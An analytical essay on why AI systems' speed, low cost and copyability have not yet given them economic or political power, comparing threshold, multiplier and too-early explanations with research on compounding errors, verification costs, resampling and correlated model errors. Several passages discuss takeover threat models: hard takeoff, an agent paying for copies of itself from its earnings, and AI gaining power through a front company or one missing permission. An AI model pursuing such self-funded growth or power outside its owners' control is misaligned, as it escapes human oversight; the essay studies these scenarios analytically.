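# Why AI's speed and copyability have not yet brought it great power: observations that would tell three explanations apart

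## What is to be explained, and what are the three explanations?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, which gives them some advantages over human workers that do not depend on skill. They run fast and cost little, and anyone with a system's files and enough hardware can make exact copies of it, run the copies in parallel, and pass on to all of them what one has learned. Writers described these digital advantages long before any AI system could do a day's office work, and some expected them to bring AI great economic and political power quickly. That has not happened. As of December 2026, AI systems do a good deal of skilled work, but people direct nearly all of it, and no AI system controls large resources of its own.

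There are three competing explanations. First, AI's speed and copyability may start to help only once a system is good enough at its work. Second, they may only scale up whatever ability the system has. Third, present systems may already be good enough, but firms, laws and equipment have not yet adapted to them.

### The digital advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives an early systematic list of the advantages of digital minds, meaning any minds that run on a computer, including "uploads", which are human minds moved into software. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten such advantages in his book *Superintelligence*. The passage is available from AI Impacts as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

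Sotala calculated that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month on them every year. Present AI systems are much further ahead of humans than that, at least in producing text. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates up to 750 tokens per second on chips made by Er's own firm, Cerebras. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so at that speed the model writes in one second what a typist at 60 words a minute writes in nine minutes. Only a select group of customers could use this service at first. Er says it is eleven times as fast as Fable 5, a leading model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which would still make Fable 5 about fifty times faster than the typist.

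Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's change to software is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model cost an average of $6.72 per task on this test at its "High" effort setting, about what a professional programmer would be paid for a few minutes.

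Copying has no human counterpart. Sotala compared it with raising a child, which in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, with perhaps another decade before the child did productive work. A digital worker needs only the hardware to run on. Sotala also cited the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that owners would keep copying the worker willing to accept the lowest wage until pay fell to the cost of the hardware, and that such workers could soon dominate large parts of the economy.

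Copies can also work in parallel, and Bostrom thought they would do so better than people. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things. A "copy clan", his term for a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. But as Sotala already pointed out, extra workers add little to a job whose steps must be done one after another.

Shared learning, the last advantage, is the one present systems have least of. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program pooling their memories from time to time, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Developers can already train a skill into a model once and have every copy share it. But the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI systems had no robust and efficient way to pick up the habits and background knowledge of a particular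 company, which most jobs require. If he is right, copies have little of this knowledge to share.

The faster mind in Sotala's example outcompetes "any mind with equal skills and resources". This leaves open how much speed is worth to a mind with *lesser* skills, and much of the disagreement among the three explanations is about that question. From here on, "competence" means how well one copy of a system does a piece of work, regardless of how fast it works, how little it costs or how many copies there are.

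More computing time does not reliably make an AI model more competent. Franzen reports that when testers raised Fable 5.2 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest, the average cost per task rose to $44.70 and the score fell. At the second-highest setting, the model scored 49.1%, the best among the leading models he compares, but still far too low for a project to accept its work without checking it.

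### The puzzle

OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, by its own count (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The best AI systems are also capable by any ordinary standard, and in the autumn of 2026 they solved famous mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Many of them now work as agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or email.

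Since AI systems are this capable, cost a few dollars a task and can run in any number of copies, one might expect them to have taken over a large share of office work by now. Patel estimates that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and thinks firms would spend trillions on AI if it could replace them.

In practice, a person or a firm sets the agent its task, pays for its computing, reviews the result and keeps the proceeds. This holds even in the accounts that Anthropic chose for its own publicity. One engineer said that, after weeks of work using other models, his team needed only days with Fable 5.2 to complete its projects and get them approved, which means that somebody still had to approve the work. Franzen advises firms that want to judge the model for themselves to count how often a person has to step in and redirect it.

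Power here means control over money, organisations and events. Sotala distinguished intelligence from what he called optimization power, "an agent's general ability to achieve its goals", which depends on allies and resources as well as on mental ability. A system could be good at proving theorems and still have no power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gave the name Decisive Advantage Thesis to the claim that digital minds would have a *decisive* edge over people, and examined how well Sotala's list supported it.

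The definition excludes the power that people get from AI. If a company grows rich by renting out agents, the company and its owners gain power, but the agents do not. Sotala expected that AI systems with an owner would accumulate property for that owner, unless they managed to set up a front company to act through. The work that AI does under human direction is still relevant, because if a thousand fast, cheap copies add little even when people steer them and correct their mistakes, it would be odd to expect more from the copies alone.

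Some would dispute that AI's effects have been limited. In *Why Isn't Everything Different Yet?*, Griffith writes that critics who see no change "are measuring at the wrong resolution". He works in software and says that about half of the world's developers have spent the years since ChatGPT appeared working out what AI changes in their particular area, while their own industry is being rebuilt. This is a fair objection to the claim that nothing has happened, but a weaker one to the narrower observation that people are still in charge of nearly all of the work, in software as elsewhere.

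### Three explanations and one trainee

Suppose an accountancy firm finds a trainee it can copy. It can have a thousand copies of her for a few dollars a job. They work through the night at fifty times normal speed, and each can read all the others' notes. A year later, the firm is earning only slightly more than before.

According to the threshold explanation, digital advantages yield little until competence passes some level, and then yield a great deal. If the trainee makes a serious mistake in one set of accounts out of five, and nobody can tell which without redoing the work, a partner has to check them all. A thousand copies of her would only give the partners more to check. But if she improves a little, enough for clients to accept her accounts unchecked, the firm in effect gains a thousand accountants at once.

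According to the multiplier explanation, digital advantages increase the value of existing competence proportionally or less, and there is no threshold of competence at which they begin to work. The trainee sorts receipts well but understands little tax law. A thousand copies of her would sort an enormous number of receipts, and the firm would gain only the value of that sorting. If she got a tenth better, the firm would gain about a tenth more, and quite possibly less, because the thousandth copy would find little left to do or learn. Patel expects something similar with AI consultants, where the first thousand would each learn a great deal from their assignments and the next thousand would learn less.

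The too-early explanation holds that AI is already competent enough to have large effects, but that these depend on adoption, reorganisation, law and equipment that are not yet in place. The trainee's accounts would satisfy clients today, but half of the firm's records are on paper, its insurer has no policy that covers her mistakes, the law requires a licensed human's signature, and the partners have not worked out how to use a thousand workers of any kind. Griffith compares this to the early electric factories, whose owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and took about thirty years to redesign the building around many small ones.

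A line of algebra shows where the disagreement lies. Let *N* be the amount of work that the copies get through, which is their number times their speed. Let *v*(*c*) be the worth of one unit of that work when competence is *c*. And let *a* be the share of the suitable work that firms have so far arranged in such a way that AI can do it. The value that AI adds is then, very roughly,

*V* = *a* × *N* × *v*(*c*).

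*N* could already be enormous and *V* is modest, so something else on the right-hand side must be small. On the too-early explanation it is *a*. The threshold and multiplier explanations both put the blame on *v*(*c*) and differ over its shape. With a threshold, *v* stays close to zero over a long range of *c* and then climbs steeply. With a multiplier it rises evenly, and today's value is simply low. (A believer in the multiplier may add that *N* overstates the case, because extra copies count for less and less.)

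Since the terms multiply, more than one can be small at once, and people who argue about this often hold mixed positions. Patel, for example, rejects the too-early explanation. He calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for abilities that the models lack, and thinks firms would take on models with those abilities faster than they hire people. But his views on what follows from the missing abilities partly fit a multiplier and partly fit a threshold. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 with a good part of knowledge work still not automated, which is consistent with a multiplier. He also thinks that a few top performers produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, and that there is a threshold at which models match those people and the impact "might be quite explosive".

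Different explanations may also hold for different kinds of work. In the accountancy firm, the multiplier explanation may fit sorting receipts, since a badly sorted receipt does little harm and each well sorted one is useful by itself. Preparing accounts that clients will rely on without checking may have a threshold. Signing an audit may require a change in the law, however good the trainee becomes. An average over the whole firm or a whole economy would hide these differences.

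### What depends on the answer

If the threshold explanation is right, there may be little warning. Small effects are what we would expect below the threshold, so years of them would be no reason to expect small effects next year. The extreme case is what Sotala and others call a hard takeoff, in which an AI system reaches a point from which it gains advantages and influence so fast that it becomes a dominant power before people can properly react. Crossing a threshold does not have to lead to a hard takeoff, since the firm with a thousand new AI accountants still owns them and can switch them off. But governments and firms, which seldom prepare before the evidence looks alarming, would have to do so in this case.

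A multiplier is easier to plan for. Its effects grow about as fast as competence and the number of copies do, so last year's figures are a usable guide to next year's, and policymakers can notice a mistake while there is still time to correct it. The effects can still grow fast if competence and computing power are both growing fast.

If the too-early explanation is right and present models are already good enough, large effects will come even if no developer ever trains a better one. Halting training would leave most of the disruption to jobs and institutions still to come. The change also might not feel gradual to the people living through it. Griffith, who thinks that AI is spreading five to ten times as fast as earlier technologies of its size, expects it to feel slow "until suddenly it doesn't".

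## How could gradual improvement produce a sudden rise in power?

The threshold explanation needs a reason why a unit of AI work would stay nearly worthless while competence rises, and then gain value quickly. Suppose a trainee accountant makes slightly fewer mistakes every month. For a thousand copies of her to become valuable all at once, some mechanism has to turn a small gain in her skill into a large gain in the firm's income. Writers on AI have suggested three such mechanisms: errors that compound over long jobs, the cost of checking the work, and a single missing skill that can keep all the others from being useful. An older argument starts from human evolution, where a modest change in brains came before an enormous change in power.

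### Errors that compound

Suppose a job has many steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the job. The agent's chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times. Setting that equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the number of steps over which the agent has an even chance:

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

An agent that is right 99% of the time has an even chance over 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693 steps, and at 99.99% it can manage 6,931. Gains lower down the scale bring much less: going from 50% to 90% takes the agent from one step to between six and seven. (Clients who want better than even odds get far less out of the same agent. At 99.9% per step, it has a 99% chance of success over only ten steps.)

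For a job of fixed length, a small gain in accuracy per step can take an agent from almost always failing to usually succeeding. If a job has 500 steps and every step must be right, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds about once in 150 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 95% of the time. On a test of single steps, the first two agents differ by less than one percentage point.

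Extra copies help the weaker agent only if somebody can recognise a success. A thousand copies with 99% accuracy on each step would produce six or seven good results and more than 990 bad ones. There may be even fewer good results, since copies of one system probably share many of their mistakes. If the firm had a checker, meaning any reliable and cheap way to tell a right output from a wrong one, it could pick out a good result, and the threshold would almost disappear.

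In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the job and that the agent never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, they gave language models a job that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list pairing common words with whole numbers, then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of giving the correct total. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

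Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. The researchers rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and the larger that share, the worse the model did at turn 100. They suggest that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the likely continuation of a string of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models lasted longer overall but still had this weakness. For such a model, the real curve is steeper than the formula's, because a slightly higher error rate also makes later errors more likely.

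Models trained to reason in writing before they answer did not have the problem, and their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 was right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini on about 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step let GPT-5 do about 18 times as many additions.

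The formula's other assumption, that agents never correct themselves, is weaker. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves lasting damage, so the agent has an even chance of completing a job of 693 steps instead of 69. Self-correction lowers the accuracy at which long jobs become possible, but the rise is just as steep, since an agent that repaired 99 mistakes out of 100 could handle jobs ten times longer still. Length stops mattering only where mistakes are easy to see and undo, as in much of programming.

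Telling a model to check its own work was not enough in the experiments. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first but ran out of working memory sooner, and the Qwen models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and agents that now work for hours at a time must be better at recovering from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of agents failing three more realistic tests, involving research questions, household chores in a text game, and a simulated online shop. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like earlier errors causing later ones, so more than half on each test had some other cause.

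The formula also treats any job with an error as worthless, but the value of a flawed job depends a lot on how much work it takes to find and fix the errors. A set of accounts with three wrong figures in 500 is still worth having if a person can correct them with little effort.

### The cost of checking

In *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, Infante distinguishes a model's ceiling, the hardest task it can sometimes do, from its floor, the easiest task it sometimes fails. The two are fairly close in people. AI systems have high ceilings and low floors, which makes them "impressive, but unreliable". He argues that once the ceiling is high enough for a job, only the floor matters, and illustrates this with a firm that translates non-fiction books.

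A book has 5,000 sentences. A human translator takes 300 hours at $60 an hour, so the book costs $18,000. Machine translation is practically free, but a person needs 100 hours, or $6,000, to compare it with the original, plus the time to redo each wrong sentence. The firm can also publish the machine's version unchecked, in which case every wrong sentence loses it $50 of future business. Let *e* be the share of sentences that the machine gets wrong. Checking and repairing the book costs $6,000 + $18,000 × *e*. Publishing it unchecked costs 5,000 × $50 × *e*, or $250,000 × *e*. The two costs are equal when

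250,000*e* = 6,000 + 18,000*e*, so *e* = 6,000 / 232,000, or about 2.6%.

| Sentences wrong | Cost with checking and repair | Cost unchecked | Human hours at the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 10% | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 5% | $6,900 | $12,500 | 115 |
| 3% | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 2% | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 1% | $6,180 | $2,500 | 0 |

The machine starts to save money when it gets about a third of the sentences right. As it improves further, human labour falls gradually from 300 hours a book to about 108. When the error rate reaches 2.6%, the firm suddenly no longer needs people, and labour drops to zero. The firm's costs don't jump at that point, because both methods cost about $6,500 there.

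At an error rate just above 2.6%, a translator who works 2,000 hours a year can approve 18 or 19 books, however many copies of the machine are running. Just below that rate, copying and speed start to matter, because the number of books depends only on computing power and demand. Infante thinks that cheaper translation would attract new customers, so employment could even rise during the long period of checking and repair and then collapse.

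He calls the $50 "totally arbitrary", and the result is sensitive to it. If an uncaught error costs $500, the firm should keep checking until the error rate is below a quarter of one percent. If it costs $5, checking never pays, and the firm should switch straight from human translators to unchecked machines once the machines get 28% of sentences right. At $50, if reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the firm should stop checking at an error rate of 3.2% instead of 2.6%, because checking is worth less.

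Most of the jump disappears if checking is quick. If a better tool cut the review from 100 hours to ten, human labour would already have fallen to about eleven hours a book by the time the firm stopped checking, so removing the last hours of review would matter much less. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, note that the first AI products to spread widely were in areas where a person can judge the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. In their account, the cost of automating work keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it falls much less because it depends on human time. They warn against using AI to check AI, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. They also expect competition to push firms into using unchecked agents too early, since much of the harm from errors falls on other people. In the translation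 example, the firm would be acting as if an error cost it $5 when the true cost was $50.

Infante's real-world parallel is the self-driving car. In 2010, Waymo had cars that could complete demonstration routes without human intervention. For the next decade and a half, fewer errors only improved driver assistance, because an alert person still had to sit in the car. Once errors were rare enough for Waymo to remove that person, it could run a fleet around the clock with little labour. A reader of Infante pointed out that people still supervise such cars remotely, and that at Waymo's rival Cruise each supervisor watched 15 to 20 cars as of 2023. The labour needed therefore did not fall to zero, but going from one person per car to one per fifteen is still a large change. Infante also concedes that real sentences vary in difficulty and that translations are seldom simply right or wrong, both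 of which would make the improvement in translation less sudden.

The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, derives a more general version. He pictures all possible tasks as points on a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to guess in between, so its error is largest in the middle of wide gaps. Let *λ* be the density of the known points, and let *q* be the amount of error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. *q* is high when stakes are low or checking is easy. Gans shows that the average error a user meets is 1/(3*λ*). A "blind" user, who cannot tell good answers from bad ones and must decide whether to rely on the AI for everything, should therefore adopt it if and only if

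*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*).

A smooth increase in *λ* thus takes the blind user from no use to complete reliance at a single threshold. As in the translation example, the benefit still grows gradually. Gans gives the net gain per task as 1 − 1/(3*λq*), on a scale where 1 is the most the AI could be worth. This gain is zero at the threshold and reaches half the maximum when *λ* is twice its threshold value. But a user who can run the AI on a million tasks gets the gain a million times, so large numbers of cheap copies make the total gain rise much more steeply past the threshold.

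Users also run into more errors than an average over the gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with a safe span of two metres and a dangerous one of eight. The average span is five metres, but 80% of the crossing is on the dangerous one. Doubling the number of supports halves both spans and leaves that share unchanged. This may be one reason better test scores have not stopped AI from making surprising mistakes.

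Gans's theorem does not apply to users who can see where the AI is reliable. They benefit at any level of AI competence, by relying on it only there. By Gans's formulas, such a user gets about a third of the maximum gain at the level of competence where a user without this knowledge gets nothing. The threshold therefore exists partly because users don't know where the AI is reliable, and it fades as people learn what a system can do or as systems get better at indicating when they may be wrong. Gans shows that this learning can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

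Cost may also keep firms from crossing the threshold. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that good accuracy is fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so firms would often do best to automate part of a task and keep people for the rest permanently. Using data on 420 tasks that involve recognising things by sight, they estimate that a single firm would profit from automating only about 11% of such work, measured by wages, mostly by automating tasks in part. This is evidence against a sudden jump, but copying weakens it. When one developer can spread the cost of accuracy over every firm that does the same task, the estimated share worth automating rises sharply, and the systems that firms adopt leave only a small part of the task to people.

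### The last bottleneck

AI can't take over a job that requires ten skills until it has all ten. Economists often model such work with the O-ring production function, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, a project succeeds only if all its tasks succeed (*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, 2025).

Suppose the job takes ten hours, one for each skill, and AI does whatever it can do fifty times faster than a person. When AI has one of the skills, the job takes just over nine hours. With five skills it takes 5.1 hours, with nine it takes 1.18 hours, and with all ten it takes 12 minutes. The ninth skill brings the total speed-up to about 8.5 times, and the tenth brings it to fifty. The tenth also removes the last person from the job, so firms can scale up the whole job by copying the AI. The part of a process that you can't speed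 up limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* applies the same idea to the economy and describes a world in which AI improves steadily but has no major economic effect until it is close to being transformative.

The order of the steps matters too. Each time work passes between AI and a person, someone has to take it over, understand it and check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that automating one step may bring little until AI can also do the steps next to it, so that a firm can hand over the whole run. The returns to better AI then arrive "only once AI quality crosses a threshold" that makes longer runs worthwhile. The paper also cites work by Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who find that automation comes in jumps for a different reason: when AI takes over some of people's tasks, they can spend more time on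 the rest.

The bottleneck argument doesn't fully explain why AI has had small effects so far. In the example, having nine of the ten skills already makes the job go more than eight times faster, which is a large effect. For the effect to stay small, the missing skills must take up most of the job's time, or people must spend most of the saved time on handovers and checks.

Firms can also redesign jobs. If the tenth skill is signing the accounts, one accountant can sign for many agents, and the change will be gradual. But a skill like noticing that something about a client is odd may be impossible to separate from the other nine, because the odd thing can turn up in any part of the work.

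Alternatively, AI may never acquire the last skill. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that if automating an essential physical task would take more computing power than will ever be available, people will go on doing it. In that case, the task would limit AI's effects and there would be no sudden jump.

The argument is stronger for power than for output. An agent that can do everything in a business except open a bank account may make its owner rich, but it still depends on the owner, because whoever supplies the missing step can refuse to. An agent could therefore do nearly all the work in an economy while having almost no power of its own, then gain a good deal of power from one more skill or legal permission.

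### Chimpanzees, humans and nuclear piles

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of gradual improvement producing a sudden rise in power. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet humans have had a far greater effect on the world. Natural selection did not speed up in the human line. Yudkowsky guesses that each improvement made the next more useful. Modelling other minds led to self-modelling, then to language and politics, which made better minds still more useful.

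*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) applies this to copying. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the paper attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. No number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human. The paper therefore informally ranks adding more minds as least valuable, making them larger or faster as more valuable, and making them better as most valuable. If present AI resembles the chimpanzee in the relevant way, we should expect a billion fast copies of it to achieve little.

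His other comparison is with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in such a pile grows if *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers, and the first self-sustaining reaction had a *k* of 1.0006. A pile with a *k* of 0.9994 would have been almost identical, but its reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky was comparing this to AI that improves itself, with each improvement leading to more or fewer than one further improvement. He expected any such system either to get stuck or to break through, with little in between.

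The same arithmetic applies to an agent that lives on its earnings. If every dollar it spends on computing brings in 99 cents, it shrinks without outside money, but at $1.01 it can pay for more copies of itself. This is probably the clearest form of threshold for economic power, though growth just above it can be slow. An agent that reinvested everything monthly would less than double in five years at $1.01, but would grow about 300-fold at $1.10. Fermi's pile, with a multiplication factor just above 1, doubled in intensity every two minutes, and his team ran it for 28 minutes before shutting it down.

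Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the evolutionary argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which should have effects almost as large. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought chimpanzees were a poor guide because natural selection had not favored usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful. He expected that if some general ability is very valuable, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get a weak form of it early.

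Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their exchange. He granted that a slightly worse system always comes first, but argued that it may come only an hour earlier, as with the pile, or may not do the job at all. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value. He also thought that law and bureaucracy would block most of the benefits of weaker systems, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes months. This last point overlaps with the too-early explanation, except that Yudkowsky expects the wait to end when some AI is capable enough to get around the obstacles.

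The answer depends largely on whether a small change could supply whatever present AI lacks. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. If so, similarly simple changes might transform AI. The comparison is imperfect, because AI models learn from human writing and so start with a culture that chimpanzees never built. But if Patel is right about learning on the job, the models are bad at adding to that culture as they work. That ability is therefore a plausible candidate for what they lack, though nobody has shown that a simple change would supply it.

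Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and Yudkowsky allowed that a system without full generality might have huge effects. Events since then have favoured Christiano on one point, because developers have made weaker systems useful enough to attract more than a billion users. His larger prediction, which involves output doubling in four years, remains open. That would require growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy is growing far more slowly.

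The translation firm shows how both could be partly right. A machine that gets 3% of sentences wrong is worth nearly as much to the firm as one that gets 2% wrong, as Christiano would expect. But the firm needs 109 hours of human work per book with the 3% machine and none with the 2% machine. If power depends on being able to do without people, small differences in competence could matter far more for power than for economic output.

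## How much do speed and copies add to a mediocre worker?

On the multiplier explanation, a thousand copies of a mediocre accountant do at most a thousand times as much mediocre accounting. That can still be worth a lot. If a job is too hard for one copy to do reliably, the firm can give it to all thousand copies and needs only one to get it right.

### Trying again

Suppose each attempt at a job succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

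1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A worker who succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Few employers would pay a person to do the same job 500 times, but 500 copies of an AI can try it at the same time.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct real problems that users had reported in software projects. Each project came with tests that a correct fix should pass. The model fixed 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% when it had 250 attempts at each, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more problems than one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

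The formula gives a much higher success rate than this. At 15.9% per attempt, 250 attempts should almost never all fail. The gap was even wider for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. It solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000 attempts, while the formula gives 86%.

The formula goes wrong because it treats all problems as equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a model that was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. By the formula, ten attempts should have been enough to solve 96% of the problems, but they were enough for only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Extra attempts help a worker with a fair chance at every problem much more than one who is good at a quarter of them and hopeless at the rest, even if both average 27%.

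These figures also count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but somebody still has to find the right answer. In software, tests can do that. For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and having another model score the answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which either method chose the right answer rose by less than a percentage point, to about 41%.

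Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stops improving. With more attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, further attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. They examined 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and hardly improved after about 64 attempts. Voting still beat a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so a right answer can win with well under half of the votes.

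Most real checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the firm uses one of the accepted answers at random. By Iyengar's formula, the chance that this answer is right can never exceed

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

however many attempts the firm pays for. Take a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. If the worker is right 20% of the time, the limit is 96%. If she is right 1% of the time, it is only 50%. The same checker makes one worker nearly dependable and leaves the other no better than a coin toss.

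Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in short programming tasks. They ran code that had passed the standard tests against a much larger hidden set. Code from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also assigned a penalty to each faulty program that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and for some weak models it was zero.

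### Why copies make the same mistakes

Asking nine accountants for an opinion helps if they make different mistakes. Copies of one AI system have had the same training, so they share its blind spots. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models estimated how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people. For the groups Claude represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

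Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI models to hard questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. On multiple-choice science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and its successors are right far more often. But consistency can rise without accuracy rising too, as happened between the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1.

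Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem. One failure did not make the next more likely than the problem's difficulty already implied. The copies share the same chance of solving a given problem, as if each tossed its own coin and all the coins had the same bias.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

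Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth only 2.6. On a second set of sentences, the panel's majority was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

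*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Voting also cannot help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That was about two and a half times as many as one would expect from how often pairs of models failed together.

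More accurate models seem a better remedy than more varied ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. In one comparison, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models' judgements.

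### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a job among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In the third, they debated with each other. The fourth had both a coordinator and debate. The study tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

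Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time. The team did better because different agents could separately study a company's filings, its operations and the news about it. On a planning test in Minecraft, one agent succeeded 57% of the time and the teams between 17% and 35%. In one example, a team had one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory everybody could already see, while a third took the only necessary step. All four kinds of team were slightly worse than one agent at repairing software. Averaged over all the tests, teams did about as well as one agent.

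Kim and colleagues conclude that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead is just as large. But on a test of ordinary office tasks, the debating team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

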